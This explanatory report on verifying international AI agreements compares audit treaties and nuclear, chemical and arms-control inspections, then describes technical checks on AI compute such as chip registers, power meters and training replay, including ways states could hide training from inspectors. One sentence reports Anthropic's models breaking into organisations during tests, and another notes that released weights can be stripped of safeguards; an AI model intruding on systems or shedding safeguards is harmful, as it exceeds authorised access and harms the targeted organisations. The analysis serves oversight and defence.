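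Trade law would probably allow such restrictions if governments designed them carefully. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules have exceptions for safety and national security. A country might have to show that its measure contributes to an important goal and that no reasonably available alternative would restrict trade less. Trager and colleagues expect effective controls based on an agreed international standard to pass this test. Without evidence that the standard makes AI safer, a rival could more easily argue that a ban was protectionist.

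| Scheme | Who checks the company | Who checks the country | What happens if the country fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | National authority | ICAO, and the FAA for airlines that serve the US | Limits on its airlines' US services |
| Shipping | Flag state or a classification society, then port officials | IMO | More inspections and detentions of its ships |
| US-listed companies' accounts | Audit firm, which the PCAOB inspects | PCAOB decides whether the country blocks inspection | Companies using its auditors lose access to US markets |
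| Proposal by Trager and colleagues | National AI regulator, or the new organisation at the country's request | International AI Organization | Other countries refuse its AI products and may withhold chips |

### From the treaty to the company

Suppose that a group of countries signed a treaty on yearly independent audits of frontier developers. The duty would reach a company in several steps:

1. The treaty says which developers need an audit, how independent the auditor must be, what the auditor may see and what powers the regulator must have.
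2. Each country passes a law with these requirements, because the treaty itself binds only states.
3. A national regulator approves auditors, receives their unredacted reports and orders the developer to fix any faults.
4. The international body visits the regulator. It reads the law, checks whether the staff are qualified and follows a sample of critical audit reports to see what the regulator did about each one.
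5. If the regulator has ignored a serious finding, the international body publishes this and sets a deadline. After the deadline, the other countries restrict trade.

The United States would currently fail at the second step. Illinois is the only state that requires an audit, and no American regulator can order a developer to fix the problems an auditor finds. The FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap, mainly for the largest developers. The EU would also need a new law, because the AI Act doesn't require a yearly audit.

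The first step is harder than it looks, because the treaty would have to limit the thresholds that developers set for themselves. Otherwise, a threshold as lax as the 90 percent in the Illinois example would pass every check. The auditor could correctly confirm that the developer had kept its promise, the regulator that the audit was sound, and the international body that the regulator had done its job, even if the model was dangerous.

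The proposal would keep a developer's secrets inside its own country, because the national regulator would act as a "firewall" between the company and the international body. Governments are more likely to accept this arrangement than to admit foreign inspectors. But some standards may depend on secret knowledge. If a developer found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the international computing threshold would be too high, but telling the international body why might help rivals copy the method. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country could recommend a new standard without giving the technical reasons, though they expect this to be less persuasive.

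### The Council of Europe convention

One binding AI treaty exists but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but not China. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that by late October only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

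The convention requires each country to have measures for identifying and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each country must also have an independent and impartial way to oversee compliance, and must report regularly to a conference of the parties. The convention does not require companies to undergo independent audits. A country could comply by requiring audits, but it could also rely on developers' own tests.

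The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each country decides whether to apply the same obligations to other companies or address their risks by "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU has declared that it will use the AI Act, so ratification adds little to what developers already have to do there. The conference of the parties will discuss countries' reports, but it has nothing like ICAO's 790 questions or the FAA's power to restrict a market. Countries could still use the convention to negotiate an audit protocol later, though those that have not ratified the existing text may be slow to accept a stricter one.

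### How well the precedents fit

Aviation regulators learn from accidents that nobody can hide. Investigators study crashes and share their findings so that other countries can prevent similar ones. Even so, countries score lowest on accident investigation in ICAO's audits, at 56 percent. AI incidents are much easier to miss. When Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, the two that the company could reach hadn't noticed. An AI treaty would probably need compulsory incident reporting before its standards could improve as aviation's have.

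Aviation standards were also mature before ICAO, founded in 1944, began auditing countries against them in 1999. Trager and colleagues cite the fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 as evidence that such a system can succeed, but for most of that period ICAO set standards without audits. The figures are therefore better evidence for common standards than for audits of regulators. Frontier AI has few agreed standards, so the treaty could start with what regulators can already check, such as whether developers report incidents, protect their model weights and give auditors access, and add limits on dangerous capabilities as testing improves.

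Commercial pressure would work on some countries. A small country with an ambitious AI company would want access to foreign customers and chips, and under Trager and colleagues' proposal it could borrow the organisation's staff to monitor its developers cheaply. The United States and China have much less to lose from exclusion. They also have more reason to distrust each other over AI than over air safety, where neither gains from the other's crashes. Trager and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a smaller group of countries could begin without the rest, and that the most advanced AI countries could have guaranteed seats on the governing board. A smaller group would agree faster, but it might leave out a country with some of the most dangerous models.

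Military AI would be outside the scheme too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds recurring exemptions for defence and national security in the countries' AI laws, and Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI. International aviation law also exempts military aircraft, but these are usually easy to tell from civilian ones, whereas the same AI model can write marketing copy and plan cyberattacks. A government could remove a training project from the treaty's scope by moving it into a defence programme.

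Checks on regulators are much better at finding governments that lack money, skills or attention than at exposing one that is deliberately hiding something. If a regulator helped a favoured company conceal a training run, it could show the international body a complete and convincing set of files, and the body would have no right to visit the company and check the files against its computers.

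## Treaties that send inspectors, from nuclear safeguards to chemical weapons

Some arms control treaties let inspectors enter the sites that a government's files describe, which makes it harder to hide something with convincing paperwork. The inspectors work for an international agency or for the other side's government. The country they visit can usually reject individual inspectors but can't choose the team.

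Under these treaties, states declare what they have and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. This works well at declared sites. Finding an undeclared site is much harder, and inspectors can do little if a government refuses to let them in.

### Counting nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each of these states must declare all its nuclear material and the design of every nuclear facility. Plant operators measure the material, and the national authority sends the accounts to the IAEA. Inspectors then count and weigh items, take samples, and check the agency's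 seals and cameras.

The basic calculation is a stocktake:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If inspectors find 517 kg, the missing 3 kg could be a measurement error or a theft. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, so 3 kg is not alarming in itself. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals and a continuous presence.

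How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, visited over 1,400 facilities and drew conclusions about 179 states.

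A state breaks its agreement if it diverts material, fails to declare it or blocks inspectors. The IAEA's board of 35 member states can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board can act if the agency can't verify that no material has gone missing, even without proof that the state is building a bomb. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation.

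### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, checked the declared material and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in places it had not declared, including other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

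After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, a team near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq's nuclear programme turned out to be far larger than outsiders had suspected. An AI auditor who checked every log at a developer's declared data centre could similarly miss a second, undeclared one.

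The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which more than 140 states have brought into force. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, the factories that make enrichment equipment, related research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces to check for particles of enriched uranium, which may remain for years after a government has removed the equipment.

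The protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it. Even where it applies, inspectors need some idea of where to look, and they often get it from satellite images or another country's intelligence service.

### North Korea and Iran

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. American satellite photographs also pointed to two undeclared waste sites. When the agency demanded access to the sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

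North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 deal with the United States. After the deal collapsed, it expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, which did not stop the programme. The inspectors had detected the violation 13 years before the test, but other governments did not find a way to reverse it.

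Iran has stayed in the treaty but has shut inspectors out of most of its facilities. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the attack later that month. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The IAEA's threshold for a first bomb is 25 kg, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten after further enrichment. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the stockpile is now. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day.

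International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors went to Iran's Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The agency reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, though this is not evidence that Iran did so.

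On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could not visit the damaged nuclear sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). Iran's critics think it is using the attacks as an excuse, but the attacks also give other governments reason to worry that a site they open to inspectors could become a target.

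### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is in some ways a closer precedent for AI because it covers private companies. It bans chemical weapons completely and applies the same rules to all 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, which ended in 2023 when the United States destroyed its last weapons.

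The OPCW also inspects ordinary industry, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and mustard gas. Each government collects data from its companies and declares every plant that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical, with the lowest limits for the most dangerous chemicals. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, from roughly 5,000 eligible sites. Most types of plant can receive no more than two routine inspections a year.

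Inspectors give two to five days' notice for most of these visits and stay between one and four days. They check that the plant makes what its government declared and that nobody is producing chemicals for weapons. They don't assess whether the plant is safe for its workers or neighbours, so their work is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment.

Companies worried that inspectors would steal their formulas. Industry associations helped shape the rules, and governments tried out inspections at real plants before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. Government officials escort the inspectors, who can read sensitive documents without taking them away. The OPCW can also set its analysis equipment to identify only the chemicals on its lists, so that inspectors don't learn what else is in a sample. The United States goes further and does not let inspectors'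 samples leave the country. This protects American companies but prevents independent laboratories abroad from checking a disputed result.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects a violation anywhere in another member's territory can demand a challenge inspection, which the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. While they wait, the inspectors watch vehicles leaving the site. The accused state can also cover equipment unrelated to the accusation.

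No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and others of breaking it. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. When a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken there but did not demand an inspection of a Russian laboratory.

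Some defenders of the mechanism think the threat of an inspection deters cheating even if no inspection takes place. This is possible but hard to test, and the threat presumably weakens each year that nobody carries it out.

The OPCW's members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures such as sanctions, and refer serious cases to the UN. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. This was a mild penalty for killing civilians, but Russia had repeatedly vetoed stronger action in the Security Council.

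### Missile quotas and factory gates

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other without an international agency. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Each side declared its missiles, launchers and bases, and together they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

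Each side also stationed up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Soviet Union still made a permitted missile at Votkinsk that resembled a banned one. The American inspectors could measure and weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and X-ray some of the missiles, but couldn't go inside the factory. This let them check compliance with the treaty's ban without seeing how the missiles were made.

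Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, although the treaty's ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. By then neither side had a right to inspect the other under the treaty. After years of fruitless talks, the United States withdrew in 2019. An AI treaty should allow inspections for as long as its limits apply.

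New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, as counted under the treaty's rules. The two countries exchanged data on their missiles and bombers twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the hosts opened the top to show how many warheads it carried. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning about their design.

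The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under the New START treaty before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them, and it suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. The United States responded by withholding some of its data. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

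The main penalty in both treaties was that a side that blocked inspectors could expect the other side to block theirs. No outside body could order either side to comply. This penalty works while both sides value the information they receive.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, though many don't. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

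The Soviet Union took advantage of this and secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly through an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. The West learned most of the details from scientists who defected.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, routine laboratory visits and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American negotiators argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a small team can restart production from a tiny sample. They also said that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American research into defences against biological attack.

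Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections could make cheating harder and more expensive even if they weren't certain to catch it, and that the chemical industry had accepted inspections. Besides the United States, several other countries were also obstacles because they wanted the protocol to loosen export controls. But no agreement was likely to succeed without American support, and members have still not agreed on a way to verify the ban.

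The objections to the protocol apply to AI too. The same computers can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model, and developers have valuable secrets.

| Treaty | What states declare | Who inspects, and how often | What counts as a violation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | All nuclear material and the design of each facility | IAEA, from yearly visits to a continuous presence | Diversion, undeclared material or refusal of access | Report to the Security Council, possibly sanctions |
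| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, and plants that handle listed chemicals | OPCW, up to two routine visits a year at most types of plant, plus challenge inspections | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons, or a false declaration | Suspension of rights, joint measures, referral to the UN |
| INF Treaty | Missiles, launchers and bases | The other side, 10 to 20 short-notice visits a year until 2001, plus factory gates | Keeping, making or testing a banned missile | Talks, then withdrawal |
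| New START | Missiles, bombers and warhead numbers | The other side, up to 18 visits a year | Exceeding a limit or refusing inspections | Talks, then countermeasures |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yearly information that many states don't send | Nobody | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | Complaint to the Security Council |

### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a treaty that would be led by the United States and China and would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

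The draft bans training above 10^24 operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only start to regulate it. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times that many operations. A developer planning to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing.

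States would also have to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared facilities that inspectors could monitor continuously. They would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

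Even this limit would not last if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, and cite research finding that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. After four years, the same 16 chips could therefore train an equally capable model in about nine days. For this reason, the draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. Such research would be much harder to inspect than a data centre. Inspectors would interview researchers, and the United States and China would place "embedded auditors" in high-risk organisations to look for banned work.

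The two governments would supply these auditors, and the draft gives private auditors no role. This makes sense for a ban, since the inspectors would be checking whether a company was doing forbidden work, and neither government would trust a firm hired by the other's companies. But it would mean giving Chinese officials access to American developers' training code, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information could leak under the treaty.

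The draft's challenge inspections would give access within 24 hours, much faster than those for chemical weapons. But they need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the chemical convention, a state can block an inspection only with the support of three-quarters of the council. The draft partly makes up for this veto by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and see everything the technical body learns.

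A country that broke the agreement could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with voluntary declarations and advance notice of large training runs. Countries that reject the halt could still use the register and inspections in a milder treaty that only required audits.

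Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled more closely on the IAEA. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with tests of frontier models, then monitoring whether countries kept to agreed safeguards, and finally trial inspections of data centres. Within each country, private auditors could assess the risks of a training run before it began. Auditors of the largest data centres could receive anonymised reports on how companies used the chips.

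*New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a treaty in which audits are even more important. Above a computing threshold, developers would need audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Of these plans, this one is closest to an international version of the audits that Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require.

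*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes inspecting the supply of computing power rather than developers' safety practices. The proposal includes a global register of chips, audits of the supply chain and reviews of computing logs. The paper compares these checks to the work of a tax agency, which suggests that officials would carry them out.

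### What carries over to AI

Nuclear accounting works because fissile material is scarce and physical, so a stocktake can reveal that 10 kg of plutonium has been taken from a store. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. In this respect, model weights are more like bacterial cultures than plutonium, and governments have never agreed on how to inspect such cultures.

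Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that anyone who downloads a model's published weights can remove its safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. He argues for controls on chips, overseen by a body that works somewhat like the IAEA, because restricting the models themselves would push users towards places nobody monitors.

Chips and data centres are closer to the nuclear case. Chips have serial numbers, and Scher estimated in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could count the chips as they left, much as the American inspectors checked missiles at Votkinsk. Data centres with 100,000 chips are also very hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies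 could probably find one with 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors could also compare the computing a data centre could have done with the computing its developer declared. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days, they could perform about 3.9 × 10^26 operations. If the developer's declared work adds up to only 2.6 × 10^26, the missing 1.3 × 10^26 would be enough to train an undeclared frontier model. But the chips might instead have been idle for a third of the time, so inspectors would need another way to tell whether the missing operations were ever performed.

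Even chips are only partly comparable to nuclear material. A laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but a chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same afterwards as one that has run a chatbot. Uranium particles remain on a wall for years, while a developer can delete its logs in minutes. The chemical convention allows a delay of 108 hours, which would be far too long for AI unless inspectors had already secured the records. Smuggling is also a problem. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months.

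An "IAEA for AI" would also have to do most of its work in two of the countries that the IAEA inspects least. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China has about 15 percent, according to data that Gomes cites. Both are among the five recognised nuclear powers, which choose which of their facilities to open, because the NPT requires full safeguards only from countries without nuclear weapons. New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention are better precedents because they placed the same duties on the great powers as on the other parties.

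Private auditors could do some of the work that plant operators and national authorities do under nuclear safeguards. An auditor would check a developer's records of its chips, training runs and safety tests. International inspectors would then visit a sample of sites, repeat some of the checks and compare the totals with electricity use and chip sales. Inspectors would not need to read every transcript, and fewer foreigners would see a developer's secrets. But an auditor hired by the developer can examine only what the developer shows it. Inspectors would therefore also need the right to visit undeclared sites, which inspectors in Iraq did not have until 1991.

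## How inspectors could check AI developers in another country

Suppose the United States and China agree that an independent auditor must examine every frontier model before its developer uses it, and that the developer must hold back any model that fails. Each government sends the other a declaration of its developers' AI chips, the large computing jobs those chips ran, the resulting models and the auditors' reports. The receiving government then has to check whether the declaration is correct and complete.

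In the 1980s, inspectors accepted Iraq's nuclear accounts as correct, but the accounts were incomplete. An AI developer could likewise declare nine models, show genuine audits of all nine, and train a tenth at a site it never disclosed.

Baker and colleagues divide the work into four checks. To confirm that a declaration is correct, inspectors must establish that:

- the declared training and other computing work took place as described
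- the resulting models, data and code meet the rules, for example by passing a required test.

To confirm that it is complete, they must establish that:

- the known data centres did no large jobs apart from the declared ones
- the country has no hidden data centres or hidden collections of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch a false training record 95 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 percent, the state will build a hidden data centre, and better checks on training records will make little difference.

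Baker and colleagues want six independent layers of checking, so that the scheme still works if one fails: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Their plan covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Smaller jobs would be too small to distinguish from measurement error, and checking them would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even home computers.

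These methods are far from ready as a complete system. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long individual methods would take to design and install. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

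### Counting chips

The simplest tool is a register in which every owner of AI chips lists the chips' serial numbers and locations and reports each sale. Governments can add new chips at the factory. The millions already sold are harder to add because nobody has tracked them centrally. An owner could leave some off the list, and inspectors would then need sellers' records, intelligence or a whistleblower to discover the omission.

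Inspectors would visit the declared data centres and compare the chips with the register. They can't open every rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, so they would choose some at random. Suppose the host has tampered with 1 percent of its racks, perhaps by substituting unregistered chips or disabling a monitoring device. A single random check has a 99 percent chance of missing this. The chance that 300 checks find at least one tampered rack is

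1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The result is about the same whether the country has 5,000 racks or 500,000, so a small team can inspect a very large industry. But the result depends heavily on how much the host has changed and how well the inspectors recognise the changes.

| Share of racks tampered with | Chance of recognising a tampered rack on inspection | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
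| 3% | 100% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% |

The inspectors must also pick the racks themselves, and the host must not learn their choice in time to repair the damage. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits could show whether anyone had moved chips. These measures don't cover chips in a building that the host never declared.

Inspectors could check the location of some chips by having a server send each chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server, and using several servers can narrow down the area. However, someone who extracts the secret key that identifies a chip can make another machine answer in its place.

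### How large a hidden site would be

A developer that wanted to train a model at the US legal threshold in secret would need 10^26 operations. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. The run then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the developer would need about 29,000 chips for that long. Scher and Thiergart equate 1,000 H100s with roughly 1 megawatt of power, so the site would draw about 29 megawatts, as much as 24,000 average American homes use. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues cite, the chips alone would cost about $870 million.

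A frontier AI data center needs a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. Satellites could photograph its construction and perhaps detect its heat. The electricity company would have records of the site, and the chip purchases should appear in someone's accounts, although a government could falsify or classify these records.

But many factories and ordinary data centres use 29 megawatts too. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, or can always distinguish them from other industrial buildings. They think searching for hidden sites may work for those with more than about 50,000 chips, while the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues put the figure at 10,000. The 29,000-chip site falls between these figures, so a treaty shouldn't depend on finding it from the air.

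A patient developer could use 10,000 chips for 290 days. It could also spread the work over 29 sites of 1 megawatt each, and the world already has thousands of data centres of that size. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for buildings.

### Watching what the chips do

In the previous section's example, inspectors couldn't account for a third of a data centre's capacity because they couldn't tell whether the chips had been idle. Power meters can help, since an idle chip uses much less electricity than a busy one.

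Meters may also show what kind of work the chips are doing. When a large model is trained, thousands of chips usually calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Power use tends to be less regular during inference, when a finished model answers requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chip can detect this synchronous training when someone hides it in work declared as inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) describes measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and work unrelated to AI, including some training hidden in sessions declared as inference.

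Scher and Thiergart point out that a government that knew about the power meters might accept 20 percent slower training to disguise it as inference. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while a meter records the approved job's power use. Later inspectors would need only the meter, and would investigate if its readings no longer matched that record.

A meter can't just count operations, because a chip's useful output ranges from under 1 percent of its maximum to about 90 percent, depending on the job. A developer could therefore exaggerate how long a declared job took and use the spare time for something else. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors work out how quickly an efficient developer could have finished the job and ask about the remaining hours. An honest but inefficient developer would also have to explain those hours.

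Network taps give more detail, because they copy data as it passes between servers. A link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps could keep only random samples. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their fastest components. Encryption can make the samples unreadable unless the operator shares the key. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a data centre ran only the declared program.

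*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic at a data centre's boundary. A device would calculate a hash of everything that enters or leaves, and note the time. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. If inspectors later had questions, the operator would have to produce data that matched the hashes and show that the declared jobs accounted for all of it. The method is meant to detect undeclared work at a known site. Inspectors would need other methods to find undeclared sites and to check whether the declared work was allowed.

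Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow connection to everything else. If the slow connection carries 1 gigabit a second, a 2-terabyte update to a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about four and a half hours to leave the group. A run with 10,000 updates would spend about five years sending them. Text answers are much smaller, so the same chips could still serve customers. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

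This looks like one of the better options for an agreement that governments need soon. But the limit could also block legitimate services that produce images or video, and developers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips.

### Security built into the chips

Chips could also sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data went in and which model came out. This would use two features that Nvidia's H100 already has. One is a secret key for signing messages. The other is confidential computing, which is meant to run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot look into.

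Evidence from the chips themselves would be the most detailed available, but inspectors would have to trust a chip that the host controls and that the host's own industry may have designed. Baker and colleagues are sceptical of current chip security. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

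One compromise is to put the existing chip in a sealed box with a simpler security processor that both countries have examined. The processor would monitor or restrict the chip's work, and the box would disable the chip if anyone forced it open. A simpler processor is easier to check for hidden functions, though both governments would still have to trust the people who made and installed it.

### Repeating part of the work

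Inspectors can test a training record by repeating part of the training. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could choose some intervals at random, start from the saved copy at the beginning of each, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they arrive at the next copy. The numbers in the two copies may differ slightly even if the developer is honest, because hardware doesn't always produce identical results, so inspectors have to know how large a difference the hardware can cause.

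Repeating 1 percent of a run of 10^26 operations would take 1,000 chips about 29 days. If the run had 10,000 intervals, inspectors would repeat 100 of them. If 3 percent of all the intervals were false, the inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false interval.

Random repeats are much worse at catching a single false join, where a developer presents the beginning of one training run and the end of another as one run. Baker and colleagues suggest checking every interval for false joins with a quick test, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. A developer might also invent a record that passes the repeats without having done the training. Rules that require a random starting point and a random order for the training data make this harder. But researchers have tested these defences only a little, and a random order doesn't suit training in which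 the model produces its own data as it goes.

No developer would send its code and weights to a rival country's laboratory. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The developer would hand over hashes of its files while it worked. It would later send the files to the centre, where matching hashes would show that nobody had changed them. The centre would run the agreed checks and release only the results.

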